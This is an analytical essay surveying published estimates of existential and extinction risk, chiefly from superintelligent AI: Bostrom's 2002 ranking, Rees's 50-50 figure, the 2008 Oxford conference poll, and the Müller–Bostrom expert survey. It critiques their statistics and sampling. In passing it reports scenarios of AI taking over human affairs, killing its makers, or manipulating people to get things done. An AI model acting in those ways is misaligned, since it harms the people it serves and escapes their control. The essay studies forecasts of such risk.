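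- **Observation selection effects.** These are distortions that arise because only survivors can make observations. The doomsday argument belongs here, and so does the earlier point that humanity's long survival offers little reassurance.
- **The simulation argument.** Bostrom had argued that people who do not believe they are living in a computer simulation must accept one of two other claims. Either humanity is almost certain never to reach a "posthuman" stage, with greatly enhanced minds and bodies, or almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He considered this pessimistic, because it rules out many of the better futures.
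- **Psychological biases.** People may overestimate dangers that make good stories and underestimate dull ones, such as everybody dying suddenly and without warning. They also tend to be too optimistic about themselves. In one survey, 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Bostrom found the evidence on how people judge risk ambiguous, and warned against applying it too readily to the whole species.

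None of these arguments yields a percentage. For instance, someone can accept the simulation argument and still think humanity is very likely to reach the posthuman stage, if they believe posthumans would not run such simulations. The Fermi paradox is also weak evidence about AI in particular. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then turned solar systems into computers would be at least as visible from Earth as its makers would have been, so the lack of any visible sign suggests that this has not happened nearby.

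Bostrom said he had no room to explain in detail how the indirect arguments affected the direct ones, and called the 25% his "subjective opinion". He gave no probabilities for the separate dangers and showed no calculation of the 25% by either method. This makes the figure hard to criticise constructively, since a reader who thinks destructive nanomachines are impossible, for example, cannot tell how much to lower it. However, even a risk of about 1% would have been enough for his case.

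### AI's place in Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom ranked the dangers in four categories. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach the posthuman stage. In a "shriek", they or their successors reach it but realise only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses whatever was valuable about it. He thought that crunches were much less likely than bangs, but that shrieks had a substantial probability.

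"Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth among the bangs, ahead of engineered diseases, nanotechnology accidents, physics disasters, natural diseases, asteroids and runaway global warming. The other AI entry, "flawed superintelligence", was second among the shrieks, behind an uploaded human mind that improves itself until it dominates everyone else. Bostrom thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability was extremely unlikely.

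The ranking puts an upper limit on AI's share of the risk but does not give the share itself. If the total risk is exactly 25%, sudden extinction by superintelligence can account for at most a quarter of it, or 6.25%, because three other bangs are at least as likely. Flawed superintelligence can account for at most half of the shrieks. Even if shrieks made up the whole 25%, the two AI entries together could not exceed 12.5%.

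This calculation relies on the ranking more than Bostrom intended, since he meant it mainly to start a discussion. The ceiling also rises with the total, which he thought might be well above 25%. Some of his other entries involved AI too. He imagined a small group using the first superintelligence to set up a repressive world government, and one of his whimpers included machine minds that copy themselves and compete until nothing that humans value is left.

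In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) described his earlier claim as being about an existential disaster "in this century", but the 2002 paper gives no such deadline. In its closest passage, Bostrom remarks that the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less" seem to come from advanced technology. If the 25% applied to two centuries, with the same risk in each, it would be about 13.4% a century, so the added deadline makes a large difference.

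### Martin Rees's even odds

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave the most alarming figure and the one that other people most often changed. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he put the odds that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century at no better than 50-50. Tickell quoted the sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot* and disagreed, because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense.

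Rees's figure is for the survival of present civilisation, so it gives no probability for human extinction. Present civilisation could end without extinction, or even an existential catastrophe. For example, governments, trade and science could collapse in 2060 and recover by 2200. The subtitle of the British edition, *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, nevertheless encouraged readers to take the figure as a probability of extinction. The bookseller QBD wrote in its description, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, that "our species" had only a 50/50 chance. In his 2009 article, Bostrom wrote that Rees thought the odds that "we" would survive the century were no better than 50%, and most readers would also take "we" to mean the species.

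The change also affects averages. Aird recorded Rees's wording correctly but placed it with estimates of total existential or extinction risk. He could express eight of the figures in that group as a risk per century. Their mean is 18.2%, or 13.5% without Rees's.

Rees worried most about the power that technology would give to individuals. In a 2003 article for Times Higher Education, he imagined millions of people with their fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. Even if each of a million people has only a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. He thought the world might never reach this extreme. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and repeated attacks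 that nobody could prevent might make society decay. His argument supports a forecast of collapse better than a forecast of extinction.

AI played a small part in Rees's case. The article warns of engineered viruses and of "bio" and "cyber" threats but does not name AI as a danger. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, lists super-intelligent robots among the book's threats, along with genetically modified organisms, self-copying nanomachines, environmental disasters and dangers from space. The reviewer considered the 50:50 figure eye-catching but largely a guess.

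### Richard Posner's refusal to give a number

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American appeals judge Richard Posner called the overall risk "significant", according to Bostrom, but did not put a number on it. He asked how much society should spend on preventing disasters of unknown probability.

One of Posner's methods was to work backwards from current spending to the probability it implied. If a government spends an amount *S* on preventing a disaster that would cause a loss *L*, and this is the right amount to spend to avoid the expected loss, the implied probability is *S*/*L*. *Reason*'s reviewer reports that Posner valued the loss from an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at 3 quadrillion dollars. At that value, spending a hypothetical 3 million dollars a year would imply a yearly probability of one in a billion. The method does not estimate the true probability,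 but anyone who thinks it is higher than the implied one has a reason to spend more. The reviewer calculated that American spending on bioterrorism implied a probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for an attack that killed 100 million Americans, and remarked that Posner could hardly call that spending too low without offering his own estimate of the probability.

Posner examined four dangers in depth: asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, a long and often scathing review, Parson (2007) explained that Posner had set aside super-intelligent machines and self-copying nanomachines because they would need decades of scientific advances to become real threats. Posner did, however, include an affectionate account of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave humanity. In *Catastrophe*, a review on an investor's blog,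 Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner had paid so little attention to AI.

Posner left AI out for reasons of timing, so his omission does not amount to a low estimate of the risk. Someone who expects AI to take decades, as Chalmers did, can still see a substantial risk by 2100.

The estimates of risk from particle accelerators were more rigorous. Some physicists feared that a collision might create a particle of "strange" matter that would convert everything it touched, until the Earth had become a dense ball about 100 metres across. Two teams estimated an upper limit on the probability from the Moon's survival for billions of years without an atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. According to Parson, a team at the European laboratory CERN put the limit at 1 in 500 million a year. A team at Brookhaven in the United States put it at 1 in 500,000, with alternatives from 1 in 50,000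 to 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions.

Even these calculations leave out the chance that the scientists have made a mistake. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) draws on work by Toby Ord and two colleagues to explain why this matters. An analysis might put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly flawed. If the disaster's probability would be one in a thousand in that case, its overall probability is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error. AI forecasters had no evidence comparable to the Moon's long survival on which to base such an analysis, so their uncertainty was even greater.

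### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

The *Stern Review* (2006), a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. The figure was not meant as a forecast.

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less than benefits today. The Stern team thought it unethical to do so merely because people would be born later. They still discounted future benefits slightly for the chance of extinction, because a flood defence that would protect people in 2200 is worthless if nobody is alive then. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, a benefit *t* years from now gets a weight of 0.999 to the power of *t*. The weights for all future years add up to about 1,000, so a steady stream of benefits has a finite value even if it never ends. Without some discount,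 the total would be infinite, and the economists could not have compared policies.

A yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095). Anyone who reads this as a serious forecast of extinction also has to accept that, at the same rate, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have practised agriculture. A forecaster who thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 0.2% or zero would also estimate a 0.1% risk for next year, but she would give humanity a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

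The rate was a single allowance for extinction, with no separate figure for AI. Aird left it out of his database because "it was not actually meant as an estimate".

### Bostrom's "10–20 per cent"

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that estimates of "10–20 per cent total existential risk in this century" were fairly typical among people who had examined the issue. He added that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement, and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

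Bostrom's note to the sentence cites two sources. An informal poll at an Oxford conference in 2008 had a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and the *Stern Review* used a figure of 9.5% over a hundred years. These round to 20% and 10%, the two ends of his range. The *Stern Review* figure was an assumption used for discounting, so only the poll recorded people's estimates of the risk. Bostrom warned that its respondents might not represent the wider community of experts.

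Both sources are also about extinction, whereas his sentence is about existential risk. In the same paper, he complained that most discussion had focused on extinction alone. If the probability of extinction alone were 10–20%, the total existential risk could be considerably higher.

The other published figures do not cluster between 10% and 20% either. Leslie's minimum comes to about 7% a century. Bostrom's minimum was 25%, but in 2002 he did not say over what period, and Rees gave at least 50% for a different outcome. Aird's database also includes a 2009 book by W. Wells, who put the risk of extinction at 0.3–0.4% a year, or about 30% a century if it stayed at that level. "Typical" therefore overstated the support for the range, which came from one poll and one assumption. Bostrom was describing what other people thought, so the sentence does not show that he had lowered his own estimate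 since 2002.

In 2009 Bostrom suggested that publication bias might explain the alarming figures given by Leslie, Rees and himself, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still found it unsettling that those who had researched the subject seemed to agree that the risk was serious. A poll could reach people who would never have written such a book, although people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are not a random sample either. The 2008 poll also covered AI separately, which none of the books and papers had done.

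## The Oxford conference survey of 2008

Bostrom's 19% came from a poll at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, which the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, gave the participants an informal questionnaire. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. For years afterwards, people quoted this figure as an expert estimate of the danger from AI, although most of the conference was about other dangers.

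### The participants and the questions

Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković organised the conference to bring together some of the contributors to their new book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, as Hughes, a bioethicist who spoke there, explained in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008). Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* describes the audience for the opening lecture as "small, and rather dapper". Twenty talks followed, on subjects such as asteroids, influenza, nuclear terrorism, insurance and climate change. Only one was about AI, and Yudkowsky gave it on the last morning.

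Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They listed eight dangers and asked about three outcomes for each: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. They also asked for the overall risk of extinction.

The wording of the questions varied by danger. For pandemics and nanotechnology accidents, only the single biggest event counted, so two pandemics that killed 600,000 people each would not reach the first threshold. For AI, the question was about the "total killed by superintelligent AI". This wording excluded deaths caused by less capable machines, deaths in de Garis's war over artilects, and a superintelligence that ruled humanity badly without killing anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom did not print a definition of superintelligent AI.

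The table gives the median answers. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are arranged from lowest to highest.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
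| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI comes seventh of the eight dangers for a million deaths but joint first for extinction, level with nanotechnology weapons.

Participants could also add their own dangers, and several named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, resource shortages, or threats nobody had yet thought of. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked what governments should do, several argued for nuclear disarmament. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people developed them first.

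### Was AI all or nothing?

Dividing a respondent's estimate for extinction by their estimate for at least a billion deaths gives the chance of extinction if at least a billion people die, because extinction would also kill more than a billion people. Dividing the medians in the same way gives 10% for nuclear war (1/10), 20% for an engineered pandemic (2/10), 50% for nanotechnology weapons (5/10) and 100% for AI (5/5). The respondents seem to have thought that a nuclear war on that scale would probably leave survivors, but that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

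Speakers at the conference described the two dangers in much the same way. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, they acknowledged that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism could cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons expert Joseph Cirincione estimated that a war using most of the American and Russian arsenals would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. For the toll to reach a billion, many people would have to die in other countries or in a famine afterwards. Yudkowsky told the audience that a war against an unfriendly AI would have no final battle and that people would have nowhere to hide. "Failure kills you immediately," he said. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say when they collected the answers, so some respondents may have filled in the questionnaire before they heard him.

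Even at face value, the medians suggest an all-or-nothing view only of the worst disasters. The median for a million deaths is 10%, twice the median for a billion, which leaves considerable room for an AI disaster that kills millions but fewer than a billion.

Nor do equal medians show that most respondents held this view. Suppose that 101 people answer both questions:

- Fifty give 5% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction.
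- Fifty give 20% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction.
- One gives 5% for both.

Both medians could be 5% even if 100 of 101 people thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably leave survivors. Ruling this out would require comparing each person's two answers. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots, which show how widely opinions varied on each question but not which answers came from the same person. Respondents could also skip questions, so the two medians may not come from the same group of people.

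### AI's share of the total

Dividing the AI figure by the total gives AI about a quarter of the extinction risk:

5 / 19 ≈ 0.26

This is only a rough indication, because the ratio of two medians can differ greatly from the share that a typical respondent had in mind. Here are two invented groups of three people that would each produce the published medians of 5% and 19%.

| | AI extinction risk | Total extinction risk | AI's share |
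|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, person A | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Group 1, person B | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Group 1, person C | 6% | 10% | 60% |
| Group 2, person A | 4% | 50% | 8% |
| Group 2, person B | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| Group 2, person C | 18% | 19% | 95% |

The median share is 10% in the first group and 83% in the second, so the real share could be far above or below 26%.

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.58%, close to 19%, but this doesn't show that the answers were consistent, because the categories overlap. The risk from nuclear wars is also included in the risk from all wars, and many deaths from nanotechnology weapons would presumably happen in wars too. An AI that killed people with nanotechnology weapons, as Yudkowsky thought it might, could count under both AI and nanotechnology weapons. The median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is 5%, higher than the 4% for all wars.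 This is possible if terrorists or lone individuals might use the weapons, but people may simply have answered each question without checking it against the others.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, pointed out a related problem with medians. Multiplying a group's median probability that superintelligence will be developed by its median probability that superintelligence would then cause extinction may not give the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. The Oxford survey avoided this by asking directly for the probability of extinction by superintelligence. But because it did not ask how likely superintelligence was to be built by 2100, readers cannot use its results to calculate the risk of extinction if superintelligence is built.

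### Reasons for caution

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, although some people might have left a question blank because they thought the probability was zero. Leaving out those answers could make the median much too high. If 40 people returned the form and 10 left the AI question blank, the reported median would be the middle of the other 30 answers. If the blanks all meant zero, the true median would be only about a third of the way up those 30 answers, and might be 1% instead of 5%.

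These numbers are invented because Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered or what share of the participants they were. *Machine Intelligence Survey*, their report on a poll at another conference in 2011, gives 35 forms and a response rate of about 41%. Without the same information for 2008, readers cannot tell whether that year's figures represent most of the participants or a small group of enthusiasts.

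Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned "unpacking bias", the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when it is broken into parts. A person might put the chance of a train delay at 10%, but then give 5% each to signal faults, bad weather and staff shortages, which makes 15%. Listing the causes brings to mind some that the person had overlooked. A list of eight ways for humanity to die out could raise the total in the same way, especially if people calculated it by adding up their earlier answers.

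The bias may also have affected AI's place in the ranking. Nanotechnology had two rows, one for weapons and one for accidents, while AI had only one. If the questionnaire had used separate rows for an AI with badly chosen goals and an AI that a government used as a weapon, the combined figure for AI might well have been higher. Dangers with no row were probably underestimated most, since respondents had to think of them unprompted when they estimated the total.

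Another problem Sandberg and Bostrom named is the "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Everyone knows of real wars and plagues, but AI disasters existed only in fiction and in arguments like Yudkowsky's. This could have led people to underestimate the risk from AI, or to overestimate it if they found those stories vivid. Sandberg and Bostrom did not try to correct for either bias.

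A few days after the conference, Sandberg (2008) wrote on his blog, in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, that simply asking people for likelihoods is prone to cognitive biases and politics, and leads them to confuse how probable something is with how much it worries them. He listed the top concerns about existential risk as bioweapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", or kinds of extinction that nobody had thought of yet. He considered all of them improbable at the time but likely to become more dangerous.

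The respondents may also have influenced one another. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors, but only if people guess independently. Beard and colleagues noted that this is hard to ensure at a conference, where participants fill in forms after days of the same talks and conversations. An anonymous online survey might help a little, though in such a close-knit field people would probably have discussed the subject already.

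### Arguments about who attended

People who discussed the survey online over the next few years disagreed about how much weight to give the answers. Some objected that anyone who travels to a conference on global catastrophes already thinks the danger is serious, so the estimates were bound to be high. Others replied that the participants might be worried because they knew more than most people. Either explanation would lead to high estimates, so the survey results cannot show which is correct.

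The participants' expertise was also disputed. Most specialized in a single danger, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons or disease, and few knew much about AI. One critic thought this made them poor judges of the future as a whole, and another suggested asking specialists only about their own danger and combining the answers. Others found the AI figure more impressive for the same reason. AI researchers might have exaggerated the importance of their own subject, but these respondents had no professional reason to rank AI equal with nanotechnology weapons and above nuclear war.

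This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't show that the respondents were well informed. Someone who has spent a career tracking asteroids has no special knowledge of whether superintelligence is possible this century, and may have trusted the few people at the conference who had studied the question. In that case the 5% estimate largely repeated the opinion of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues.

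### How others used the figures

The 19% estimate spread well beyond Bostrom's 2013 paper. Vice reported that "a 2008 survey of experts" had put the probability of human extinction this century at 19%, and compared this with the *Stern Review*'s 9.5% and Rees's even odds that civilisation would survive. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* was more careful. In 2021 the article still included a table of the survey's extinction estimates, but it called the survey informal and repeated the warning to take the results with a grain of salt.

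Some people who wanted to persuade others to work on existential risk relied on the survey because they had little else. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 forum post, was by someone who had been telling people that the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 10%, or between 5% and 19%. The 19% came from the Oxford survey. The 5% came from a Vox article, and the writer did not know where Vox had got it. If it was the survey's figure for AI, the low end of the range covered one danger and the high end covered all of them, so the range did not show how much opinions about extinction differed. The writer admitted that the best support for the 10% was an informal survey from a conference. One reader was shocked that "knowledgeable people" gave such high estimates, and thought they implied that everyone in the effective altruism movement should work on existential risk.

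Beard replied in the same discussion that it is sometimes better not to put numbers on such risks. He had found that even when researchers publish a range, commentators pick out a single figure and ignore the rest. Beard and colleagues wrote in their appendix that the survey's estimates for individual dangers had no time frame, but Aird thought this was wrong. The opening paragraph of the survey report supports Aird, since it applies the 2100 deadline to disasters of every type.

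In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) used the survey's 5% estimate for a billion deaths to argue that engineered diseases deserve attention before AI does. He attributed the estimate to "scholars in the existential risk community", although the survey's respondents were a much more mixed group. To be generous to those who feared AI, he then assumed a 5% chance *each year* that a superintelligence would end civilisation. The survey's 5% covered the 92 years to 2100, or about 0.056% a year if the risk is constant, so his assumption was about 90 times as high. He calculated that such a machine would be no more dangerous than 50,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in any year, and he thought biotechnology would give that many people such a chance sooner.

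## Surveys of AI researchers and conference attendees

Few respondents to the 2008 Oxford questionnaire worked on AI. Between 2009 and 2013, three teams asked people closer to the subject how likely AI was to turn out badly. All three told respondents to suppose that human-level AI, or something near it, already existed, so their results are conditional probabilities.

In about 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that some of them answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie published no percentages for the size of the risk, but his poll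 shows that AI researchers were already divided about it four decades before the surveys described here.

### The AGI-09 conference

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for researchers who wanted to build general AI. They published the highlights in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and the full results in a journal paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). All but four of the respondents were doing AI research. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations. The survey was on paper and was not anonymous, and its response rate is unknown.

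Participants estimated the probability of a strongly "negative-to-humanity" outcome from the first AI to pass the Turing test in three cases: if it came from an open-source project, from the United States military, or from a private company seeking profit. To pass the test, an AI must hold a conversation well enough to be taken for a human. When some participants asked which version of the test this meant, the surveyors told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through five minutes.

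Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% regardless of who built the AI. Only four gave the same probability for all three developers, so most thought the developer mattered. They disagreed about which developer was most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

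"Negative" could cover outcomes much milder than extinction, so the four high answers are not estimates of extinction risk. One respondent expected AGI to eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. A person who regarded mass unemployment as strongly negative could have answered 60% without expecting anyone to die.

The sample was also unusual. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, notes in its summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, that people at such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism about how soon human-level AI will arrive. That does not make them optimistic about its effects, but Goertzel and colleagues thought that hope for a good outcome was a core motive for much AGI research. People with that motive would be expected to give low estimates of harm, which makes the four high answers more striking.

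Two years later, Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed a two-question survey to people who had registered for the AGI-11 conference. Sixty of more than 200 replied, and about 85% of them thought that AGI would benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. This figure is a share of respondents, so it is weak evidence of how much risk they saw. Someone who gave AGI a 70% chance of ending poverty and a 30% chance of killing everyone could reasonably have answered that it would benefit humankind.

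### The Winter Intelligence conference

On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford and received 35 responses. They defined a human-level machine as one that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills, which is a higher standard than passing the Turing test. Respondents divided their probability among five possible ultimate consequences of such a machine and of machines beyond it, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

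Respondents assigned most of the probability to the two ends of the scale. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals had given a lot of weight to both extremes, so the pattern was not just the result of a split between optimists and pessimists. A typical response of this kind might have given 40% to extremely good, 35% to extremely bad, and 25% to the outcomes in between. One would expect such answers from people who accepted the argument that a powerful machine's effects depend on its goals.

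The text of the report gives no average for any of the five outcomes, so it has no figure to compare with the 5% from 2008. It does say that people who expected human-level AI later tended to put more probability on neutral consequences, and that those who thought an open-source project was likely to develop it first tended to put more on an extremely good outcome. The second group may have trusted open-source developers, or optimistic people may be more likely to favor open source.

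Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences among philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and everyone else. But there were only six philosophers and eight people from AI and robotics, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

Respondents also estimated the probability that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at Jeopardy that February, a prediction that could be checked within weeks. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. A single event can't show whether the respondents were good forecasters, but these specialists were only mildly confident a month before the event.

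In a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg called the survey a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". Its dates for human-level AI resembled those from earlier surveys, and he remarked that the people who answer such surveys seem to have similar mental models. The surveys may therefore agree only because similar people answer them.

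### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom's next survey, with the philosopher Vincent Müller, was meant to reach beyond that circle. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised;
- participants in two conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and the other on its impacts and risks;
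- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers;
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and then say how positive or negative its overall long-run impact on humanity would be. As in 2011, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The table gives each group's mean answers.

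| Group | Invited | Replied | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 88 | 43 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited | 100 | 29 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
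| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The 18% in the bottom right-hand corner and the 31% for the two bad outcomes together became the best-known results. Both figures depend heavily on who replied. The AGI group, the most worried of the four, made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. The overall figure for existential catastrophe would be about 12% if each group were weighted by the number of people invited, and 14% if all four were weighted equally.

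The answers from the most cited researchers are more useful, because Müller and Bostrom chose them for their standing in the field rather than for attending a particular conference. On average, these researchers assigned a 60% probability to the two good outcomes and 8% to an existential catastrophe, a third of the AGI group's figure.

### Why the groups differed

Müller and Bostrom described the philosophy and AGI groups as "theoretical" and the other two as "technical". Going by the group averages, the theoretical groups together put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 22%, and the technical groups put it at about 7%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* later gave the figures as 20% and 7%, and described the more worried group as people in the philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields". But according to Müller and Bostrom, the vast majority of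 the AGI group did technical work. They differed from most of the field in aiming at general intelligence rather than working on narrower problems.

Part of the gap comes from different expectations about what would follow human-level AI. In another question, respondents estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in the philosophy group, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most cited researchers. If only such machines could cause an existential catastrophe, the risk once they existed would be about 27% for the AGI group (24/90) and 16% for the most cited researchers (8/50), which reduces the gap from a factor of three to less than two. These calculations are crude because they divide means by medians and ignore machines that arrive more than 30 years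 after human-level AI.

This does not explain the philosophy group's answers. They were hardly more inclined than the technical researchers to expect superhuman machines, yet they gave catastrophe an average probability of 18%. Their averages for the five outcomes all lie between 17% and 24%, close to the 20% each that someone with no opinion might enter. Many people at that conference distrusted bold claims about AI, and some may have felt they had no basis for favouring one outcome over another. If so, the 18% was partly a result of the form listing five outcomes. This is only a possibility, because averages can also be similar when people with strong views disagree.

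The AGI group had also spent several days at events where people discussed the dangers of AI, and Müller and Bostrom sent them the questionnaire about ten days later. Only seven of the 111 had come solely for the conference on impacts and risks, but the two events shared a venue and much of their audience. The philosophers received the questionnaire more than a year after their conference.

These results do not show which group had better judgement. The AGI researchers had thought more about general AI and its consequences, but they had also chosen a field where high expectations for the technology were normal. The most cited researchers knew more about how real systems failed, but many of them may never have considered the question. They may also have been reluctant to believe that their life's work could end in disaster.

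Müller and Bostrom invited respondents to explain their views and published the remarks online in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Prominent technical researchers disagreed about the danger. The roboticist Wolfram Burgard had no fears and wanted far more intelligent machines in transport and manufacturing. Stephen Muggleton, who works on machine learning, thought that sales of books and films were driving the present fear of AI. Tom Dietterich, another machine-learning researcher, saw little incentive to build machines with broad freedom to act, and thought the chief danger was that they might get things done by manipulating people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, expected AI to be harder to control than engineered organisms, and wrote that the field needed to "grow up" and take itself seriously.

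### What the 18% measures

The 18% is the mean of the probabilities given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents, not the share of experts who predicted a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten made a similar mistake about a later survey, reporting that 5% of the experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome when the median expert had given such an outcome a 5% chance.

Nor can the 18% be compared directly with the 5% from the 2008 survey, which was a median. A few high answers can raise a mean a long way without moving the median at all. Suppose that ten people estimate the risk. Six say 2%, two say 20% and two say 64%:

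mean = (6 × 2 + 2 × 20 + 2 × 64) / 10 = 18%

The median of the ten people's estimates is 2%, but a different summary of the same estimates gives a risk of nearly 20%.

The 2008 estimate of 5% was a median, while the 2013 estimate of 18% was a mean. That change could account for the whole difference, so the two figures don't establish that experts had become more worried. The mean was also well above the median in a later survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

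Müller and Bostrom used medians elsewhere in their paper and did not explain why they switched to means. Means have the advantage of adding up to 100% across the five outcomes, which medians may not. Müller and Bostrom also put the raw answers online, so readers can calculate the medians.

The condition that high-level machine intelligence is built makes little difference to the estimate for most respondents, because they thought it would be met. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such machines would exist by 2075. If someone with that view puts the risk at 8% once the machines exist, the overall risk from machines built by 2075 is 7.2%. For a sceptic who sees only a 10% chance of ever building them, the same 8% becomes 0.8%. The question also had no deadline, only "in the long run", whereas the 2008 respondents estimated the risk of extinction before 2100.

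Respondents with different values could also apply the labels differently. David Davenport, one of the respondents, thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, and called this "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. Anyone who answered on that basis would have put human extinction under one of the good outcomes. Bill Hibbard worried less about AI wiping people out than about it letting a small group dominate everyone else. Someone with his concern could have chosen "on balance bad" or "existential catastrophe", depending on how permanent they thought the domination would be.

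### Who answered and who refused

Seven in ten of the people Müller and Bostrom approached did not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of AI's failures. If many others did not reply for the same reason, the results exaggerate how seriously experts took the danger.

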